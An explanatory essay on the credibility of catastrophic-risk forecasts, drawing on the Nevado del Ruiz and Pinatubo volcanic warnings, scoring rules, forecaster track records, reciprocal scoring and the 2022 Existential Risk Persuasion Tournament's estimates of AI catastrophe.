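# What Makes a Forecast of Catastrophic Risk Credible to the Public and Policymakers

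## What credibility means for a forecast of catastrophe

A forecast is a statement about a future event, usually with a probability and a date. Forecasts of catastrophic risk concern events that would kill or ruin very large numbers of people, such as a great volcanic eruption, a pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and ordinary people have to decide whether to act on such a forecast before anyone can check it, so their decisions depend heavily on whether they find it credible, which its accuracy only partly explains.

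On 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, melted part of the summit ice cap and sent mudflows called lahars down the river valleys. They buried the town of Armero and killed at least 20,000 people there, most of them at home. Five weeks earlier, the national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, had finished a hazard map. According to *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of a field study of the disaster, the map showed Armero completely inundated, and the accompanying report put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100 percent if the volcano erupted.

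Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted on a far larger scale in June 1991. This time, a joint team from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology and the U.S. Geological Survey had persuaded officials to evacuate the area. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, the forecasters' account by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, reports that more than 60,000 people fled before the worst of the eruption, which killed between 200 and 300. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that at least 5,000 lives and $250 million in property were saved, at a total cost of about $56 million. These figures come from the agencies that made the forecast, but no one disputes that the evacuation saved thousands of lives.

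The Colombian scientists were right too. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) describes a long period of official scepticism that ended only when a small steam explosion on 11 September made the danger visible. Many officials then believed the warning and prepared for an eruption. But the government would not risk an early evacuation or a false alarm, and the scientists could not say which day people should leave. The Pinatubo team was luckier, because the clearest signals came in the last ten days before the eruption. Even so, Punongbayan and colleagues write that the eruption almost overtook them.

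### Accuracy, belief, warrant and fairness

Four properties of a forecast are easy to confuse. Accuracy is whether events turn out as the forecaster said. Perceived credibility is how much an audience believes the forecast. Warranted credibility is how much the evidence about the forecast and its maker justifies believing it. Legitimacy is whether the people affected accept that the forecasters worked fairly and that governments may base decisions on the forecast.

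Any of these can occur without the other three. If a resident of Armero had dreamed in October 1985 that mud would bury the town within weeks, and the neighbours had laughed, the forecast would have been accurate, but the other three would have been absent.

Officials at Pinatubo nearly believed a forecast that lacked the other elements of credibility. On 19 May 1991, an overseas colleague who had looked at early earthquake records faxed the team to say that the earthquake swarm was "not very dangerous". Punongbayan and colleagues note that Filipinos tend to defer to foreign experts, and that this advice could have been disastrous without the team's other measurements. Officials would probably have believed the forecast even though it was wrong, rested on one kind of data, and gave people living near the mountain no say.

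A forecast can also be warranted without being believed or seen as legitimate. In May 1991 the Pinatubo team could not distinguish the earthquakes under the volcano from those recorded at Long Valley in California, where similar unrest had gone on for years without an eruption. A geologist who had advised precautions at Long Valley on that evidence would have had grounds as good as the Pinatubo team's earthquake data, even though no eruption followed. If residents had scoffed and complained that nobody consulted them, the forecast would still have been warranted. Legitimacy can exist without warrant or belief. If every household in a town voted on the odds of an eruption, people might accept the procedure as fair but doubt the resulting number, with good reason.

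### Credible, salient and legitimate

David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues offer a widely used account of why officials act on some expert knowledge and ignore the rest. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) summarizes the account and, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, draws on more than 30 case studies. A longer companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines its three criteria. Knowledge is credible to people who think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face, at a time and scale they can use, and legitimate if they see the process behind it as unbiased and respectful of their concerns. Audiences judge all three, so credibility here means perceived credibility, and farmers and legislators may reach opposite conclusions about the same report.

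Their main claim is that knowledge has to meet a minimum standard on all three counts with several audiences at once, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large international review, had little effect because it addressed questions that did not interest the treaty members it was meant for. Off Newfoundland, government scientists estimated cod stocks from the offshore fleet's catch data and had no way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were reporting. The inshore fishermen rejected the estimates as both wrong and unfair, and the stock later collapsed.

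Strengthening one attribute can weaken another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but critics can then say that politics shaped the science. Excluding outsiders can make the results less useful. In conventional crop-breeding programmes, scientists kept farmers out of field trials because they needed standard conditions. The research was credible, but the crops lacked the taste or storage qualities the farmers wanted. The Pinatubo team faced a similar trade-off when the U.S. Air Force offered it space and helicopters at Clark Air Base. The helicopters would improve its data, but the Philippines and the United States were negotiating over the future of the bases, and some people suspected that the warnings served the American side. The team accepted the offer and tried to protect its neutrality by giving all its information to the Philippine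 Office of Civil Defense first.

Jebeile (2024), in *From regional climate models to usable information*, argues that salience and credibility unavoidably conflict in local climate projections. Swiss users want to know about their own valley, so modellers refine results from a 12-kilometre grid to a 2-kilometre one and convert temperatures into measures such as heat stress. Each of these steps adds uncertainty. Jebeile thinks legitimacy does not conflict with credibility in this way, whereas Cash and colleagues warn that wide participation can make science look tainted. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Jebeile uses credibility to mean that the science is reliable, which a fair process need not harm, while Cash and colleagues use it to mean that people believe the science, which they sometimes do less when participation is wide.

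The attributes can also increase together. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which forecasts the effects of El Niño for Hawaii, Guam and other islands, uses rainfall and streamflow data from local managers in its forecasts. The managers trust the forecasts partly because they describe rivers the managers know.

The framework is loose as a theory. Cash and colleagues maintain that thresholds exist but do not say where they lie, and they admit they found no formula for the balance. Anyone looking back at an ignored report can find some attribute it lacked. The framework works better as a checklist. It helps with Ruiz, where the weak point by October 1985 was salience more than credibility, because the map showed officials where the mud would go and they needed to know when.

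### How a probability forecast works

Forecasters usually answer "when" and "whether" with a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong, so testing the forecaster requires many forecasts. These can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30 percent if about 30 out of 100 events given that probability happen.

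A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. If it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain every morning will be very well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Evaluators therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas that grade each probability against the outcome.

Forecasters often start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. A car insurer might use drivers of the same age in the same city. The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. People near Ruiz could look back over 140 years without a deadly mudflow and conclude that there was little to fear. A 1985 Civil Defense booklet on what to do in disasters covered about a dozen hazards but left out volcanoes. INGEOMINAS looked at restless volcanoes around the world and pointed out that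 earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions about 25 percent of the time. If that figure is the share of such episodes that ended in a large eruption, the chance of one at Ruiz was about one in four. Both comparisons used true facts about the past, but only the second took account of what the volcano was doing that year.

### Three grounds for a probability

A sceptic can reasonably ask how a forecaster arrived at a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three possible bases: past frequencies, a model of the process that would produce the catastrophe, and the forecaster's own judgment.

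Frequencies work well for forecasting events that recur in similar form, such as car accidents. Models can also forecast events with no recorded cases, such as an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Because the system is purely physical, they can use these to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, extend the curve to larger impacts, and estimate the energy at which the damage becomes global.

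Models of more complex systems are less reliable, even when the forecast comes true. At Pinatubo, the team measured about 500 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day on 13 May. Emissions increased tenfold over the next two weeks, and the team inferred that magma was rising. Later analysis suggested that emissions had instead increased because underground water that had been absorbing the gas was boiling away.

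Forecasters who have neither frequencies nor a model to rely on must use judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 100 or more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied forecasting accuracy, is more optimistic about forecasting events that look unique. He observes that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent but belonged to wider classes of events, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this approach may hold in geopolitics, but they deny that anyone can estimate the odds of losing control of a superintelligent machine from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution.

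That is a strong objection to using a precise figure to justify a costly rule. It is weaker as advice to an official who has to decide what to do, because a decision to leave things as they are also depends on an assumption about the odds.

Forecasts of AI progress draw on all of these grounds. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability. A full timeline spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance reaches 50 percent. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power pointed to AGI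 in the 2030s.

Small differences in how advanced AI is defined greatly change when it is forecast to arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Both dates were earlier than in a survey one year before, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. A forecast of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely serious harm is once such systems exist, and trends in computing power provide very little evidence about that.

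### Why catastrophes are a hard case

Catastrophes have few precedents, and human extinction has none. The Pinatubo scientists knew nothing about the warning signs that had preceded the volcano's earlier eruptions, and almost nothing about the signs that precede any eruption of that size. They concluded that they could not promise a specific prediction, so they offered a five-level alert scheme instead.

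The outcome may also be decades away. Pinatubo's great eruption came about ten weeks after its first small explosions, and in that time officials could see the volcano's activity confirm the scientists' warnings. People deciding now have no such evidence for a forecast about 2100, and Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting still lacks resolved forecasts on which to test calibration. Punongbayan and colleagues described the same problem in their own field, writing that volcanologists will lack credibility "unless and until the volcano erupts and proves them right", by which time it is too late.

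Policy can also change the outcomes being forecast. Evacuation prevented most of the deaths that scientists had feared from Pinatubo, but it had no effect on the eruption, so anyone could check that part of the forecast. With a technology, governments may be able to prevent the event itself. If no disaster occurs, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it. Conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event if a government adopts a stated policy, reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it, because people can check only the forecast for the policy that the government chooses.

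### What officials ask and what the public asks

Officials want a forecast they can use in a decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to officials unless they also know whether a given action would change it. They must be able to explain the number to the people their decision will burden. They also have more immediate business. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on the governance of AI or biotechnology, and several of them thought that governments improve their defences only after a disaster. The sample was small and came through personal contacts, so it can't establish how common this view is.

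Members of the public can seldom check the evidence, and Cash and colleagues find that people in this position judge instead by who took part, which organisation is speaking and whether it has been right before. The public also needs to know what to do. At Pinatubo, the alert level "eruption possible within 2 weeks" meant that scientists could no longer rule out an eruption in that period. Many people first thought it meant the volcano would erupt in exactly two weeks and then, after an explanation, that it would certainly erupt within two weeks.

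Officials can also misjudge how the public will react to a warning. Members of the Colombian Congress feared that news of the danger at Ruiz would cause panic, yet the field study found no sign that the warnings frightened the public. In the Philippines, a nun who worked with the indigenous Aeta people on Pinatubo's slopes told the scientists that the Aeta would happily accept a premature warning but worried that one might come too late.

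## Track records and why rare events resist them

Forecasters of rain or elections soon build a record that anyone can check, but forecasters of catastrophes usually can't. If one puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, both will see no catastrophe in almost every year. Calculating how long it takes to tell them apart starts with how to score a single forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

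The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a hypothetical forecaster who gave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 40 percent chance of losing power by the end of 2016. Assad stayed, so the squared gap is 0.4², or 0.16. If he had lost power, it would have been 0.6², or 0.36. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles every score but does not change the rankings.

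The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecaster gave Assad's survival 60 percent, so the penalty is −ln(0.6), or 0.51.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
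| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Brier and logarithmic scoring treat probabilities near zero differently. If the event happens, forecasters who said 1 percent and 0.1 percent get almost the same Brier score, but their log penalties differ by 2.3 points. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinite log penalty, which no later score can offset. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for tournaments on threats to human survival.

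Both rules are proper, meaning forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which simplifies to q(1−q) + (p−q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

The term q(1−q) matters when forecasters choose their own questions, because it is largest for events near 50 percent. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, can protect that average by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 percent. Answering one would be expected to make the average worse even if the forecaster knew the probability exactly. A fair comparison therefore requires that forecasters answer the same questions or that their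 scores be adjusted for difficulty.

### How an observer learns who is skilled

An observer can use Bayes' rule to judge a forecaster's skill from past results. The observer starts with some odds that the forecaster is skilled and, after each result, multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the result is from a skilled forecaster than from an unskilled one.

Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled, and skilled forecasters answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly while the others answer half correctly. The odds that an unknown forecaster is skilled start at 1 to 9. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After 8 correct answers out of 10, the probability of skill has risen from 10 percent to 43 percent. After 16 out of 20 it is 84 percent, and after 24 out of 30 it is 97 percent.

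The same method can compare two forecasters who state probabilities. For each question, an evaluator divides the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it, then multiplies these ratios together. The natural logarithm of the product is the gap between their total log scores, so a lead of 3 points amounts to odds of about 20 to 1. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same war may provide little more evidence than one.

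### What the geopolitical tournaments established

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies, sponsored four yearly forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Mellers and colleagues report that it gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together.

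These people stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. If luck had put them at the top, their results should have slipped back towards the average in the following year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, reports that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. Working in elite teams probably explains some of the superforecasters' persistence, since the project also found that teamwork improves accuracy, but the correlation covers ordinary volunteers too.

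*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from a later IARPA competition to compare two ways to predict forecasters' accuracy, their past accuracy and psychological tests taken before the forecasting began. The tests, especially those of intelligence, were helpful while results were scarce, but past accuracy became the better guide as results accumulated.

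So forecasting skill exists and lasts, at least for questions like these. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose events that their experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance, because nobody can stand out on questions that are hopeless or obvious. They add that no one had tested whether the same selection and training would produce teams that could forecast very unlikely disasters. The questions also closed within about a year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

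### One percent or a tenth of one percent

Suppose Rosa puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1 percent a year and Karl puts it at 0.1 percent. Rosa gives a quiet year, one without the catastrophe, a probability of 0.99 and Karl gives it 0.999, so each quiet year multiplies the odds that Karl is right rather than Rosa by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After ten quiet years the evidence favours Karl by 1.09 to 1, and after fifty by 1.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes ln(20)/ln(0.999/0.99) years, or about 331. A single catastrophe favours Rosa by 0.01/0.001, or 10 to 1, and cancels the evidence from about 254 quiet years.

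Karl may never get his 331 quiet years, because even if he is right, there is a 28 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to count it in Rosa's favour, so every record that people can examine will favour the lower estimate.

If Rosa and Karl disagreed about eruptions, they could collect quiet years faster by watching 331 similar, independent volcanoes for one year. No such collection exists for extinction, and smaller disasters are a poor substitute. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extrapolates from a database of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. Deaths per attack follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking the result seriously. The data cover three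 orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000 or more.

The public also tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards anyone who always predicts one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every one of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5 percent alone, which is like looking only at disasters, the extremist had the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

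Rosa could lose out in this way too. Suppose a third forecaster, an alarmist, says 50 percent every year, and the catastrophe comes after ten quiet years. The alarmist beats Rosa by 50 to 1 if only the final year is scored, but Rosa is ahead by about 18 to 1 over all eleven years. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scoring rules, which put more emphasis on the extreme part of the range in every case, even when the outcome is ordinary, and so still reward honesty. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar remedy for single-number forecasts, though neither method can supply the evidence that is missing when no events have occurred.

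### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast separate sets of events and know the exact probability of each event. The probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F reports them unchanged, while G reports anything below 1 percent as 1 percent. They calculate that for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better average score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

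These are rough figures, because the derivation drops the constants. A direct calculation for the logarithmic score goes as follows. Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. Only a share ε of the events fall below it, and G's expected loss on those is small, so over all events G's average penalty is worse than F's by about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The penalties themselves vary far more than that from one event to the next, with a variance of 0.25 (the essay uses about 0.1). After N forecasts each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(0.5/N). For F to come out ahead 95 percent of the time, the expected difference has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

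N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion.

That is about twenty times the published figure, which seems to strengthen the argument. For the Brier score, the same method gives about 1.9 trillion, which agrees with the published figure.

Nearly all of this number comes from assuming that F and G forecast different events. F may draw harder questions than G, and it takes billions of forecasts for that luck to average out. If both forecast the same events, that luck cancels out, and their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1 percent. About 110,000 forecasts are then enough with the logarithmic score, and about 80,000 with the Brier score. Of the 110,000, only about 1,000 concern events below 1 percent, and only about five of those events would happen. The other 109,000 don't help distinguish F from G, so a tournament could leave them out.

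A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who says 1 percent and one who says one in a million. If each gave the same estimate on 300 independent questions and none of the events happened, the evidence would favour the lower forecaster by 20 to 1. Their conclusion that overestimates of tail risks are "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong as a statement about scoring. However, it is hard to find several hundred suitable questions that will close soon enough to be useful.

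This is a serious difficulty for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor make another argument that the arithmetic does not address. An excellent record of predicting elections would not be a reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Similarly, a thousand well-judged forecasts about dams, epidemics and coups would show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities, but not that they understand superintelligent machines. A record of forecasting AI milestones, which can accumulate within a few years, is more relevant, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it as evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones.

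They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Because the logarithmic penalty for wrongly saying zero is infinite, they think a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will do best to report the higher end of it. They are right in a sense, but the higher estimate need not be a distortion. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should report about 0.5 percent, which is also the right number to use in weighing costs against benefits.

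### The case for giving numbers anyway

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied to the essay in a personal capacity, arguing mainly that everyone in the debate already relies on probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers will interpret that word very differently. A number is clearer, and it also lets people see how a forecaster's opinion changes with events.

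In the reply's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10 percent. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the U.S. power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, would then raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier, who gives it an 80 percent chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2 percent. So their disagreement about the distant future becomes partly a disagreement about something people can observe.

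The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already gives a total of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated total. This kind of inconsistency can be found without waiting for a catastrophe. But consistency is a much weaker test than accuracy, because a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong by any amount.

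The reply also cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community gave it a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. The invasion began on 24 February. This was a good forecast, but it concerned a war within the next year, and its probabilities were in the range the IARPA tournaments had already covered.

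Tetlock and colleagues make a related case against critics who would rather prepare for extreme events than estimate their odds. They argue that preparation is expensive and that choosing which threats to prepare for requires judging how likely they are. They concede that the benefit of their methods may shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event must be for that to happen. Their argument for estimating odds is convincing, but it gives officials no reason to trust one forecaster's probability over another's.

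### Grading forecasters on one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one way to choose between forecasters sooner, designed for questions that nobody can settle in time or at all. Organisers recruit people with strong records, split them into two separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The results are available as soon as both teams have answered. A forecaster who expects the other team to search honestly for the truth should do the same, because the best way to predict that team's answer is then to estimate the right one.

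Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee a careful answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable, because once everyone has settled on it, nobody gains by changing alone. To show that forecasters will settle on the careful answer, Karger and colleagues have to assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

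Even a hard-working forecaster has a reason to ignore a revealing article in an obscure language if the other team will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to keep team membership anonymous.

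The main evidence for the method is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. They told one randomly chosen group that prizes would go to those closest to the real outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. They awarded the control group's prizes by lottery. On the main measure (lower is better), the median scores were −0.53 for people predicting the outcomes, −0.52 for people predicting the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes but better than the control group.

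This is good evidence that people work as hard to predict a skilled panel as to predict the world, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants predicted a separately recruited panel, not one another. The panel was also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which tied its forecasts to the facts. Two teams predicting each other's views of the year 2100 would have no such tie. Every question in the study also closed within a month.

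Karger and colleagues also ran a true two-team version, in which two teams of a dozen strong forecasters each estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect U.S. deaths from Covid-19. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the scoring rewards agreement, and both teams can make the same mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions hold for AI catastrophe. Extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth if there is little evidence to find. Forecasters may also have an easier way to predict one another, because the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, has published its results. Its superforecasters gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. In a repeat of the tournament, someone asked to predict the superforecasters could just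 adjust that figure slightly for recent news. If many did so, the estimates would converge without anyone having learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in their 2022 report that the logic of the method "breaks down" unless organisers can block lazy shortcuts.

### Short-term signs of long-term danger

As a second substitute, the same report proposes scoring forecasters on near-term events that bear on the distant outcome. Suppose one school of thought gives some warning sign a 60 percent chance of appearing by next year and another gives it 10 percent. If the sign appears, the evidence favours the first school by 6 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. A handful of independent signs like this could provide as much evidence as centuries of waiting would in the case of Rosa and Karl.

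Good signs are hard to choose because they must be both reasonably likely and informative about the catastrophe. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the odds of a wider catastrophe, but it is so unlikely that asking about it would teach an observer almost nothing. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far likelier but barely changes the long-run risk. The report suggests ranking candidate questions by an "evidence ratio". This is the gap between forecasters' average estimate of the catastrophe's probability if the sign appears and their average if it does not, divided by the typical spread of estimates within each case. If the averages are 6 percent and 2 percent, and the estimates in each case have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the ratio is 2. A question about who wins baseball's World Series would have a ratio close to zero because the answer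 has almost no bearing on the risk.

The ratio measures how strongly forecasters believe a sign matters, and they may all be wrong. A school that correctly predicts rapid progress in AI has earned some trust on that subject, but the short-term questions may never test whether such progress leads to disaster. According to the report, no one yet knows how quickly the connection between early signs and later outcomes fades, and there is no objective way to check that the experts have picked the right signs.

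### What forecasters gain from their reputations

The forecasters discussed so far have mostly reported what they believe, but people who forecast for a living may have reasons not to. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen work out what these reasons imply in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, which compares a forecaster who wants clients to think well of his or her judgment with one who wants to win a contest.

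A simplified example shows how concern for reputation can discourage warnings. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a financial crash next year at 5 percent, and an analyst then sees private evidence that points to a crash. Skilled analysts read such evidence correctly 90 percent of the time and unskilled ones 50 percent. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which kind this one is, and both are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the evidence raises the chance of a crash only to 11 percent. An analyst who predicts a crash will therefore probably be wrong, in which case clients who take the prediction at face value will cut their estimate of the chance that the analyst is skilled from 50 to 17 percent. An analyst who predicts calm will probably be right, which raises the estimate to 64 percent. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate is 22 percent after predicting a crash and 59 percent after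 predicting calm. The analyst's reputation therefore benefits from predicting calm, even though clients would have paid to know that the risk had doubled.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the audience expects honesty, forecasters shade their forecasts towards what people already believed. This is herding, even though no forecaster needs to copy another. An audience that understands the incentive will correct for it, but it cannot recover the information forecasters held back, and the forecasts it gets are vaguer than they could have been.

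A contest with one prize has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 analysts all believe the chance of a crash is 5 percent. If they all say so, each has a 1 in 100 chance of the prize. An analyst who says 30 percent instead will lose if there is no crash but win outright if there is one, which gives a 5 in 100 chance. Exaggerating raises the chance of winning even though the scoring rule is proper, because the analyst now cares about finishing first and not about the score. The prizes for the most accurate participants in the reciprocal scoring experiment created a mild form of this incentive.

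*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, offers some support for the theory of reputation. As the theory predicts, people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, although some of their behaviour did not fit the theory. Rare catastrophes involve very little of this uncertainty, since nearly everyone expects a quiet year, so the temptation to suppress a warning should be at its strongest.

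An agency that faces the same ministers every year is in much the same position as the analyst with clients. An unknown commentator has less reputation to lose and more to gain from one spectacular success. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, much of the attention went to the economists who had predicted it, and people credited them with superior foresight.

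## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because anyone can look up test scores and company revenues a year or two later. If the people who forecast progress best also agreed on how dangerous AI is, their record would be a reason to believe them about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether the best forecasters do agree.

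### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, about half superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI and other threats to humanity. They worked on 172 questions, some due within two years and others not until 2100. An overview that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute describes a four-stage process in which participants made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while working in teams.

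The organisers offered participants money both for being accurate and for persuading one another. They rewarded accuracy on questions due to be resolved by 2030. For later questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting the answers of both experts and superforecasters. They also gave prizes to people who explained their forecasts well.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for AI:

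| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (about 30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent) but less likely to cause extinction (0.074 percent). Despite the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction from AI, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats.

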